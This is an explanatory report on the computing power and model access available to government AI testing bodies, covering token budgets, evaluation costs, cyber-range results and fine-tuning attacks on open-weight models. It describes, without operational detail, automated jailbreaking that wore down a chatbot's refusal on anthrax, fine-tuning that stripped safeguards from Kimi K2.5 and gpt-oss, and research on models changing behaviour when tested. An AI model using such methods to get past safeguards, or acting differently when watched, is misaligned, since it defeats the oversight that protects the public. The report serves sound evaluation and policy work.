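# Computing power available to government AI safety institutes and regulators

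## What government testers do, and whose machines they use

Since 2023, several governments have set up bodies to test the most capable AI models, such as those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and to research the dangers they may pose. The testers want to know, for instance, whether a model can break into a company's network or help someone make a biological weapon. This work takes skilled staff and computing power, and the amount of computing power needed varies enormously with the kind of test. Governments rent it, borrow it from public supercomputers or receive it from the companies whose models they examine. Some tests can run only on the company's machines, which gives the company a say in whether they happen.

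### The testing bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, a government team that began work in April 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute that November at a summit at Bletchley Park, and it was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute says it receives £66 million a year. Its job advertisement *Director AISI* lists about 200 staff in June 2026, more than 100 of them technical. The institute has no regulatory power, and its researchers do not learn how companies train their leading models, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute, however, claims "privileged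 access" to developers' methods.

Its American counterpart has had three names. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the body became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It works through voluntary agreements with developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its budget is about one-eighth of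 AISI's, and in November it had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Unlike the other two, the European AI Office has legal powers. It is part of the European Commission, which set it up in 2024, and it enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, carry out evaluations and request access to models, and companies that refuse risk fines of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. Three days later, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported that an additional 38 people would begin monitoring companies; it is unclear how far the two figures overlap. The Office sent its first formal requests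 for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

### Compute and how to count it

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI model. Most of it comes from specialised chips called GPUs. A GPU hour is one GPU running for one hour, so sixteen GPUs running for a day provide 384 GPU hours, whether a government owns or rents them.

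A model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and inference means running the finished model. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often shorter than a word, and developers usually charge for inference by the token. A tester who uses a company's model over the internet therefore measures compute in tokens or money, and may never know how many GPU hours the company used to produce the answers.

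Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but a closed model's weights stay with its developer, and everyone else uses the model over a connection the developer controls. The weights of a large model are of little use without a lot of hardware. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills a terabyte of memory. Nvidia's H100, a common chip of the last few years, holds 80 gigabytes, so holding such a model takes 13 of them, which in practice means two servers with eight chips each.

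### Four kinds of work

Capability tests measure what a model can do, and running them requires inference. The simplest are sets of questions, for example on laboratory methods in biology. In more demanding tests, the model works as an agent, with software that supplies tools and lets it take many steps on its own. AISI often uses "capture the flag" tasks, in which the agent must find a string of text hidden in a target computer system. One of its larger exercises simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which The New York Times reported would take a skilled human about 20 hours. An agent may read and write an enormous amount of text, so testers set a token budget, which limits how many tokens it may use on each attempt. A hypothetical test with 100 tasks, ten attempts at each and a budget of a million tokens per attempt could use up to a billion tokens, which would cost $10,000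 at $10 per million. With a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, the same test would cost up to $1 million. Grading adds to the cost because AISI uses a second model to mark answers to open-ended questions against experts' criteria.

Other tests try to get past a model's safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop it from helping with harmful requests. These tests also use inference, spread over a great many attempts. They rely heavily on human ingenuity, and compute lets testers try their ideas many more times. In a session that The New York Times watched, a chatbot refused to explain how to make anthrax, so AISI's team used its own algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts until the model gave in. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

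In a fine-tuning attack, the tester trains the model further on a fairly small set of examples to remove its safeguards or draw out a dangerous skill. Testers do this to learn what an attacker could achieve. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) argued that testers need fine-tuning to see the full range of what a model can do, and AISI lists it among its methods. Fine-tuning requires either the model's weights or a service through which the developer does the training for the tester.

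Such an attack can take little compute. By a common rule of thumb, inference takes about two arithmetic operations per token for every weight in use, and training takes about six. Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens therefore takes as much arithmetic as running the same model over 30 million, or 3% of the billion-token test above. Training also needs several times more memory, so it may require more chips at once. Even so, a body with enough compute for long capability tests can probably run many fine-tuning attacks, if it has access to a model it can fine-tune.

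The computing power needed for independent research depends on the question. AISI studies, among other things, whether models notice that they are being tested and change their behaviour, and some of that work needs only inference. Other questions require models that do not yet exist. To find out how a trait depends on a model's size or its training data, a researcher needs a family of models that differ only in that respect. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* noted that such families are useful for predicting what future models will do, but that developers often withdraw older models once newer ones are out. A government laboratory can train its own family from scratch at small scale. Doing so at large scale is much harder, because training on 10 trillion tokens takes a million times as much computing power as the fine-tuning run above, for a model of the same size.

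Some of the most informative tests use very little compute. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model by hand for days, and in "uplift" studies one group of people attempts a task with the model's help and another without it. More chips would not increase the supply of specialists, such as biologists, for this work. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, for which compute is the main input.

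### Four sources of compute

Testers first use the developer's servers. They send their questions over the developer's connection, and the developer's chips do the inference. With this developer-provided access, the government buys no hardware, and the developer sets the terms, including how many requests a tester may send per minute. Some of this access is free or comes as credit. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would support a new AI Biosecurity Lab, separate from AISI, with up to £200 million in model credits. That is about three times AISI's yearly funding, but such credits pay for using the donor's models, not for training one's own.

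A testing body can rent cloud machines by the GPU hour from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It can get them quickly, choose what runs on them, and give them up when a project ends, but the bill grows with every hour it keeps them.

An in-house cluster is a set of chips that the testing body owns and keeps on its own premises or in a secured room. It costs a lot up front, and because its size is fixed, it sits idle in quiet weeks and can't meet demand when work picks up. Its advantage is secrecy, since a test set on chemical weapons is itself dangerous and some governments would rather not send it to anyone else's computer.

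National supercomputers offer a testing body far more chips than it could justify buying, but it must share them with university scientists and others. The UK groups its national supercomputers as the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, with more than 5,000 chips, and Dawn in Cambridge. AISI has priority access to them, which helps most with training and with research on open-weight models.

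### Why chips alone do not open a closed model

A government that bought ten thousand of the best chips still could not run a closed model on them unless the developer shared the model's weights. Developers guard weights closely for security as well as commercial reasons. A thief could run a stolen copy without paying, remove its safeguards and use it for attacks, and nobody could recall the copy. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list theft, tampering and reverse engineering among the risks of giving outsiders deeper access, although they think technical and legal precautions can probably contain them.

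A closed model can run outside its developer's own data centre. Developers let some cloud companies host their models under contract, and NIST says that its agreements support testing in classified environments. All of this still needs the developer's approval. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial that AISI and Anthropic ran with OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy tools. They put a model and AISI's secret set of biology questions into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents neither side could read. The enclave ran only code that both sides had approved, and it issued certificates to prove this. After setup, the evaluation took under two hours. Because both sides must approve the code, either can veto a test. Charnock and colleagues add that such tools probably need to become more efficient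 before anyone can rely on them for very large computations.

Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone with enough chips can test them without asking the developer. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its public release in June 2026. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A government that relied wholly on its own machines would therefore be studying hacking ability some months behind that of the best closed models, and it would miss whatever was new in them.

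### Levels of access

Developers can give testers anything from very little access to full access. The most limited form is access to the public product, with its safeguards on. This is the right version for testing whether the safeguards hold, but it is a poor guide to capabilities because the model may refuse tasks it is able to do. Charnock and colleagues also point out that limits on the number of requests may leave too few results for sound statistics. If access begins only at release, any warning comes too late to affect the decision to release.

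The next level of access is a version of the model with safeguards reduced or removed, called "helpful-only". NIST says developers frequently supply CAISI with such models. The tester uses the same kind of connection as before, so the weights stay where they are. The level after that is a fine-tuning service, in which the tester sends training examples, the developer's machines adjust a copy of the model, and the tester questions the result. The developer can see or restrict the training examples, so the tester may be able to do less with the model than a thief with the weights could. In its early account of its methods, the AI Security Institute listed both kinds of access as important for good evaluations, along with the ability to switch safeguards on and off.

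The highest level of access is to the model's weights. With them, a tester can examine the model's internal activity, train it in any way and repeat the work years later. A government can do all of the testing on its own chips only at this level.

Researchers classify types of access differently. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning as part of full, "white-box" access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) groups it with training data and company documents under "outside-the-box" access. *Frontier AI Auditing* also observes that outsiders' access still depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to plain questions and answers. The European AI Office's new powers may change that in Europe. Elsewhere a developer can narrow or end access, and AISI lost early access to American models for 17 days in 2026.

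Testers are also short of time, which increases the computing power they need at once. AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. AISI's early plan allowed one to two weeks for its lightest round of automated tests, including checking and reporting, and several weeks for the deepest. Running a billion tokens in four days takes far more chips at once than spreading them over a month, and the developer must set those chips aside for the tester while it is preparing a launch.

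The table matches each kind of work with the compute and the access it needs.

| Work | What it consumes | Source of compute | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Inference, sometimes in very long runs | Developer's servers for closed models; any source for open-weight ones | A version with safeguards reduced |
| Tests of safeguards | Inference, in thousands of attempts | Developer's servers for closed models; any source for open-weight ones | The product with its safeguards on |
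| Fine-tuning attacks | Some training, then inference to measure the result | Developer's servers for closed models; cloud, in-house cluster or supercomputer for open-weight ones | A fine-tuning service or the weights |
| Independent research | Anything from light inference to training from scratch | Mostly cloud, in-house cluster or supercomputer | Often the weights; none from a developer if the researchers train their own model |

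## How much compute a capability test needs: the UK institute's token-budget experiments

An AI agent that fails a hacking task may lack the skill, or it may have run out of tokens before it could finish. Until late 2025 testers could mostly ignore the difference, because agents tended to lose track of what they had tried or fail to recover from a mistake, and after that a larger token budget did not help. In March 2026 AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that this no longer held for the newest models, and that the budgets testers normally set could make a model look much less capable than it was.

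### The March 2026 study

AISI did the work with Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models. Each tested models released before and during November 2025 on part of its own private collection of hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, while Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. A turn is one action by the model and the computer's response.

An agent writes only a small part of the 50 million tokens, which would fill several hundred novels. At every step the model rereads the record of the attempt so far, and all of that text counts toward the budget each time. If the record averages 100,000 tokens, 500 steps use up the 50 million. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI used compaction, in which software replaces the older part of the record with a summary and the agent continues.

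The newer models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so testers who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models could not solve those tasks. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of between five and six points per doubling. At that rate, another five or six points would require a budget of 100 million tokens, and the same gain again would require 200 million.

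At the 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's attempts cost under $1 on easy tasks and up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. These are small sums for a government, but the total is higher because a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several attempts at each.

AISI and Irregular ran enough attempts to show that larger token budgets help, but too few to estimate the success rates precisely, so the curves could shift with more data. They also could not fully separate the model's contribution from that of the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its memory. However, newer models gained more than older ones in the same type of scaffold, so the scaffold alone cannot explain the gains.

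### Which tests gain from a larger budget

Hacking might have been a special case, so AISI's researchers then tested other subjects. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that anyone can run. They added earlier AISI results from two hacking tests, bringing the total to 12 models.

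Each model made ten attempts at every task, five with feedback on whether its answers were right and five without. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but a second model ended the attempt once three answers in a row were equivalent. If every attempt at the five public benchmarks had used its whole budget, the experiment would have consumed about 330 billion tokens. It used far fewer, because at least 65% of attempts on every benchmark ended before the budget ran out.

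A single long attempt also shows what would have happened at every smaller budget. The researchers note how many tokens the agent had used when it first reached its best score. They score the attempt as zero at any budget below that number and give it its final score at any budget above it. Averaging over all attempts gives a curve of success against tokens, without separate runs at 1 million, 5 million and 10 million. This method assumes that an agent with a smaller budget would have worked in the same way.

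The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget that published tests typically use and the budget in the experiment.

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the experiment (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 | Command-line computer tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
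| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (hard questions) | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, much of the gain came from feedback. Agents that were told whether each answer was right gained 15.5 points, compared with 8.3 points for those that were not.

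The software figures are much smaller than those in AISI's July 2026 summary, *More compute, more capability*, which says that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the same two software benchmarks by about 25%. Most of the difference comes from the starting points. Published software tests often already allow many millions of tokens, so the table measures only the effect of adding more. A testing body that follows the more generous published practice will miss little of a model's performance on software tasks, but it will miss a lot if it stops at 1 million tokens to save money.

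HealthBench is the clearest case of a test that needs little compute, because all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying out an attack. It cannot check a medical answer in this way. McFadyen and colleagues are more cautious, because the model that graded the answers may have failed to recognise better ones, or the scaffold may have been a poor fit for the benchmark. Neither publication covers tests of dangerous biological or chemical knowledge, so it is unclear whether scores on those would level off as early.

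The hacking tests were at the other extreme. McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as flat if its slope near the end of the budget implied that a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. None of the ten models had a flat curve at 50 million tokens on AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks. Even that budget, 20 times the 2.5 million AISI uses for comparisons over time, was too small to measure the most these models could do.

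Newer models used fewer tokens on four of the six benchmarks where the researchers could compare generations, but this may not reduce the compute needed for testing. Newer models also solved a larger share of the tasks on all six, and on four of the six the gains came more from harder tasks, which tend to take more tokens. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

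McFadyen and colleagues credited the best answer an agent gave in an attempt, even if the agent later replaced it with a worse one, which probably overstates the models' ability on some tests. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. Counting the best answer seems fair for hacking, because an attacker can see whether a break-in worked. It is less fair for questions where the user can't tell which of several answers is right.

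Outsiders often cannot tell what token budget was used to get a score. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 publications that reported results on these benchmarks and found that 42 gave no token limit. When a government's result differs from a developer's, the difference may therefore be due to the token budgets as much as to the models.

### Time horizons

A model's percentage score depends heavily on which tasks are in the test. A time horizon instead describes the model's ability as a length of task, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explains the institute's method. AISI gives every hacking task a human completion time, based on timing experts for over a third of the tasks and on expert estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on all the tasks and fits a curve showing how the success rate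 falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the success rate on the curve is 80%.

With a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. This means that it should succeed four times out of five on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The model itself may take more or less time.

AISI kept the budget at 2.5 million tokens even though it knew this understated what the models could do. A constant budget makes old and new models comparable, and without it the newest models succeeded so often on the longest tasks that the institute could not calculate a horizon. Using the fixed budget, it estimated in February 2026 that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

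The July results show how much this estimate depends on the token budget. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about four hours at 50 million. For the most capable models at the time, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend among models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens and 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million. At the midpoints of those ranges, 45 and 79 days, the horizon would grow about 275-fold and 25-fold in a year, respectively. These figures are not forecasts, but a government that planned its cyber defences using the smaller budget would expect far slower change.

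The 14-hour figure is less well supported than the finding that horizons grow with the token budget. In May, the longest task in AISI's collection took 12 hours. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and few of those had been timed with people. Unless AISI had added longer tasks by July, 14 hours is an extrapolation beyond the longest task the models attempted.

Horizons depend on the token budget because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI took 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and found the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each one. That number follows a power law, meaning it is proportional to the time a person needs for the task raised to a fixed exponent, which AISI puts at roughly 0.7 to 1.0. AISI reports that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long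 task, and billions for a week's work.

AISI does not say whether the exponent applies to tokens or to human time, but its examples fit much better if human time is proportional to tokens raised to the power of 0.7 to 1.0. Suppose a one-minute task takes 5,000 tokens. With an exponent of 0.7, a one-hour task then takes about 1.7 million tokens and a 40-hour task about 340 million, which is close to AISI's description. If the exponent applied to human time instead, the one-hour task would take at most 300,000 tokens and the 40-hour task at most 12 million. The horizon results also fit the first reading better. With an exponent of 0.7, 20 times as many tokens should allow tasks about eight times as long, and the horizon of the best models grew sevenfold.

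A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that worry governments most. However, the link between task length and token use is loose, and AISI has tested it only on hacking and software. It may also change as models learn to use fewer tokens. In an extreme example, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks. The test was MirrorCode, from the research group Epoch AI, in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch.

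Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for the rising cost of running models. Models are taking on larger tasks, which would also cost more if a human did them, and they may be using more compute relative to the human cost of the same task. Larger tasks alone are enough to raise a testing body's costs, because a test built from week-long tasks would cost far more than one built from hour-long tasks even if the compute needed for an hour of human work never rose.

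### The cyber ranges

AISI's longest tests are its cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to carry out a whole attack. By spring 2026 AISI had published results for seven models on two of these ranges. One, The Last Ones, has a network of about 20 machines and involves the 32-step corporate attack mentioned earlier.

The institute raised the token budget as the models improved. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, shows that older models such as GPT-4o had ten attempts of up to 10 million tokens each. Several later models had 15 attempts at 10 million and five at 100 million, and the newest had ten at 100 million. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step range, and did so in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, and was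 still improving when it reached the token limit. A later version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and the second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten.

No model in AISI's tests completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. In a 10-million-token test, every model would have appeared unable to take over the network, including some that could do it with more tokens.

Ten attempts are still very few. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% after three successes in ten, and 26% to 88% after six. Such a test can prove that a model is able to complete the range, but it can hardly rank two models that both complete it sometimes. Rare successes are also easy to miss. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed The Last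 Ones once in ten attempts at 100 million tokens, by then the standard limit. If its true success rate is 10%, five attempts would all fail 59% of the time, and ten would all fail 35% of the time.

The ranges are easier than many real networks because they have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI plans to add both, which will probably make attacks longer and require larger token budgets.

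### What it costs to test one model

At the March average of $10 per attempt, a test with 100 tasks and ten attempts at each would cost roughly $10,000 per model. Ten dollars for 50 million tokens is $0.20 per million. At that rate, the same 1,000 attempts would cost $200,000 with a billion tokens each, and $2 million with ten billion each.

That rate is probably too low for the best models. An attempt can end early when the agent finds the flag, so the average $10 attempt in March may have used well under 50 million tokens. A better estimate comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, which gives the cost of a 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range. At the developers' advertised prices, this was about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, or $0.85 per million tokens. The same attempt cost less with open-weight models, an estimated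 $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Prices for this kind of work are similar in late 2026. For *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic lists prices per million tokens of $8 for text the model reads, $40 for text it writes, and $0.20 for "cache reads", which are passages the developer's servers have already processed and stored. An agent rereads its own record at every step, so the price of cache reads strongly affects the total cost. Suppose that 95% of the tokens in an attempt are cache reads, 4% are new text to read and 1% are text the model writes. A million tokens then cost $0.91 ($0.19 + $0.32 + $0.40), excluding any charge for storing the text. Without the cache they would cost about $8.30.

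The table gives the cost of 1,000 attempts at each rate, assuming that every attempt uses its full budget.

| Basis of the estimate | Price per million tokens | 50 million tokens per attempt | 1 billion | 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's average in March 2026 | $0.20 | $10,000 | $200,000 | $2 million |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.012 | $600 | $12,000 | $120,000 |
| GLM-5.2 | $0.46 | $23,000 | $460,000 | $4.6 million |
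| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $0.85 | $42,500 | $850,000 | $8.5 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2, with the mix above | $0.91 | $45,500 | $910,000 | $9.1 million |

AISI can easily afford the tests in the 50-million-token column. The billion-token test of Fable 5.2 would cost about 1% of its £66 million a year, so it could afford such tests for a few models but not for dozens. The ten-billion-token test of that one model would cost about a tenth of AISI's yearly funding, or most of the budget of its much smaller US counterpart. However, a task that takes an expert ten minutes doesn't need a billion tokens. If only ten of the 100 tasks got a billion tokens per attempt and the other 90 got 50 million, the test of Fable 5.2 would cost about $132,000.

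In its publications on these experiments, AISI gives costs but does not say whether developers charge it for tokens, so it is unclear how much the institute pays. In another project, its engineers used leading models to look for weaknesses in the institute's own research platform. AISI put the cost of the tokens at under £1,000 but did not say who paid. If access were free, the developer would bear the cost and have more reason to care how long the tests run.

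The token price also excludes the cost of running the simulated computers that the agents attack. Ten simultaneous attempts at The Last Ones need about 200 of these machines, running for as long as the agents do. Even a funded test may not go ahead, because AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after an incident it disclosed in August 2026.

For very long attempts, time may be a tighter limit than money. At 100,000 tokens per step, a billion-token attempt takes 10,000 steps. If each step takes 30 seconds, the attempt lasts three and a half days, and a ten-billion-token attempt lasts about five weeks. More chips allow more attempts to run at once but do little to shorten each one, because each step depends on the one before. A testing body that gets a model less than a week before release could just about finish the billion-token attempts. To run 1,000 of them in four days, it would need the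 developer's servers to process almost three million tokens a second.

Splitting the budget into many shorter attempts would save time, but it does not suit every task. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long. The ten short attempts raised the success rate by 28 percentage points on HealthBench and by 19 on Humanity's Last Exam. They added only three to six points on the software and mathematics benchmarks, where an agent builds on its earlier work, and only when the total budget was large. The newest models gained least from the split, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath.

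### Ways to spend less

The easiest way to save compute is to use large token budgets only for questions that need them. AISI measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by giving each model five attempts at 70 tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It then repeated the comparison with 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per attempt, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. At $0.85 per million tokens, the small test costs at most about $740 per model and the large one about $20,400. The small test was enough to identify which models were similarly capable, but not to determine how dangerous any of them was.

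Testers can also stop repeating a task once they have measured its success rate precisely enough. Normally they fix the number of attempts in advance, so a task that a model always solves gets as many attempts as one it solves half the time. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, free software from AISI that determines during the test when to stop. The tester first chooses how precise the result should be, for example a range five percentage points wide, and puts the tasks in random order. After each batch of attempts, the software calculates a credible interval for each task and for the whole group of tasks, using the group's results to steady the estimates. This interval is the range that should contain the true success rate with 97% probability. Sampling stops when the interval is narrower than the target or has stopped shrinking.

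Stopping early is most dangerous when a model succeeds very rarely, because one success in 200 attempts may be what the tester is looking for. So if the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop treats the interval as five times wider than it is, which makes it test for longer.

Pilditch tried the method in nine settings, most of them with 200 questions and ten attempts at each. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts, with scores that differed from those of the full test by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The savings on long hacking tests will probably be smaller. All nine settings used question-answering or writing benchmarks, and none had a success rate low enough to trigger the safeguard for rare successes, which Pilditch tested separately. On tests marked right or wrong, as hacking tasks usually are, the method would have saved 59% to 84%. AISI's hacking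 test also has only five attempts per task, so there are fewer to cut. AISI's *Optimal stopping* says that leaner tests may save less, but that cutting even a few attempts is worthwhile when each is long and expensive. The method doesn't shorten individual attempts, and it can cut almost none from a single cyber range with ten attempts.

Another way to choose a token budget is to compare the cost per success, which Irregular proposed measuring as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In a hypothetical test, 100 attempts are made at a set of hard tasks, at $0.85 per million tokens. With 5 million tokens each, the attempts cost $425, and if two succeed, the cost per success is about $210. With 20 million tokens each, they cost $1,700, and ten successes bring the cost per success down to $170. With 50 million, they cost $4,250, and 14 successes bring it back up to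 about $300, because most of the extra money goes on attempts that had already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular found the same fall and rise in their own results and suggest that testers look for the budget where the cost per success is lowest.

A government can use the lowest point to estimate what an attacker would have to pay, and so judge who could afford the attack. But a tester who wants to find the limits of a model's ability needs to go past that point. In the example, a tester who stopped at 20 million tokens would miss four successes. The larger budget costs $2,550 more, or about $640 for each extra success, which a hostile state might gladly pay.

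Testers would save the most compute by predicting the results of long attempts from short ones. If the success rate rises by a constant amount with each doubling of the token budget, a tester can run the model up to 10 million tokens, measure the slope and extend the line. For example, a model that succeeds in 30% of attempts at 2.5 million tokens, 36% at 5 million and 42% at 10 million gains six percentage points per doubling. Going from 10 million to 50 million tokens is 2.3 doublings, so the predicted success rate at 50 million is about 56%. Testers would then need only a few 50-million-token attempts to check the prediction.

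Such a line overestimates performance if the curve levels off just beyond the last measurement, as HealthBench scores did early on. It can also underestimate performance when a model has no successes at the smaller budget, because extending a flat line gives zero. On The Last Ones, every model had a completion rate of zero at 10 million tokens, but some completed the range at 100 million. Partial progress, such as the number of steps an agent reaches, may be a better basis for predictions, but an agent can get permanently stuck at a particular step. In July 2026 AISI said it was developing forecasting methods and "minimum informative budgets", the point beyond which more tokens no longer let a model complete harder tasks. By late November its blog listed no results from either project.

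## Fine-tuning attacks and training research on open-weight models

A capability test measures a model as its developer released it, however large the test's token budget. An attacker with the weights can fine-tune the model first, so testers who want to know what it could then do have to fine-tune it too.

### What a test of the released model misses

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. It scored zero on one set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, so the score didn't measure its knowledge of the subject. OpenAI's researchers had also trained a private copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that this copy scored higher than human experts on the same questions.

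Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make the process laborious. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without input and output filters. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

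The simplest attacks are cheap. *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (April 2026) examined an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, though the figures given here come from secondary sources. According to a summary titled *Kimi K2.5*, one tester cut the model's refusals from 100% to 5% in about ten hours of work. Both that summary and Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* report that the compute cost under $500. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, that is under 250 GPU hours.

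### OpenAI's worst-case test

Removing a model's refusals reveals the capabilities it already has. Wallace and colleagues also wanted to find out how much an attacker could add. They imagined a skilled group that had at least a million dollars to spend on GPU hours and could train a finished model much further, but could not build one from scratch.

The training relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and behavior that earns a reward is strengthened. One run rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly 0% without harming its general abilities. Other runs trained it on biology tasks, with access to a web browser, and on 264 capture-the-flag hacking challenges.

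The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. It still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, where it led by one point. On four outside tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it was about level with o3. Training on hacking had much less effect. The score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and neither the original nor the trained model completed any of OpenAI's cyber ranges without hints.

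The researchers attributed the difference to the fact that the original model never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon, and it had already had a lot of training against such failings. That explanation may not hold for newer models, which are much better agents and might gain more from narrow practice.

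OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the results and concluded that the trained model did not reach "High" capability in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI rates a model "High" if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. The group's conclusion contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

A government has reasons to want its own version of this test. OpenAI was judging its own product, and it underestimated what attackers could do with rival open-weight models because it compared its trained model with rivals that nobody had trained in the same way. But OpenAI used its own reinforcement-learning software, which it considers among the best in the industry. A government with weaker tools might produce a less capable version of the same model and wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

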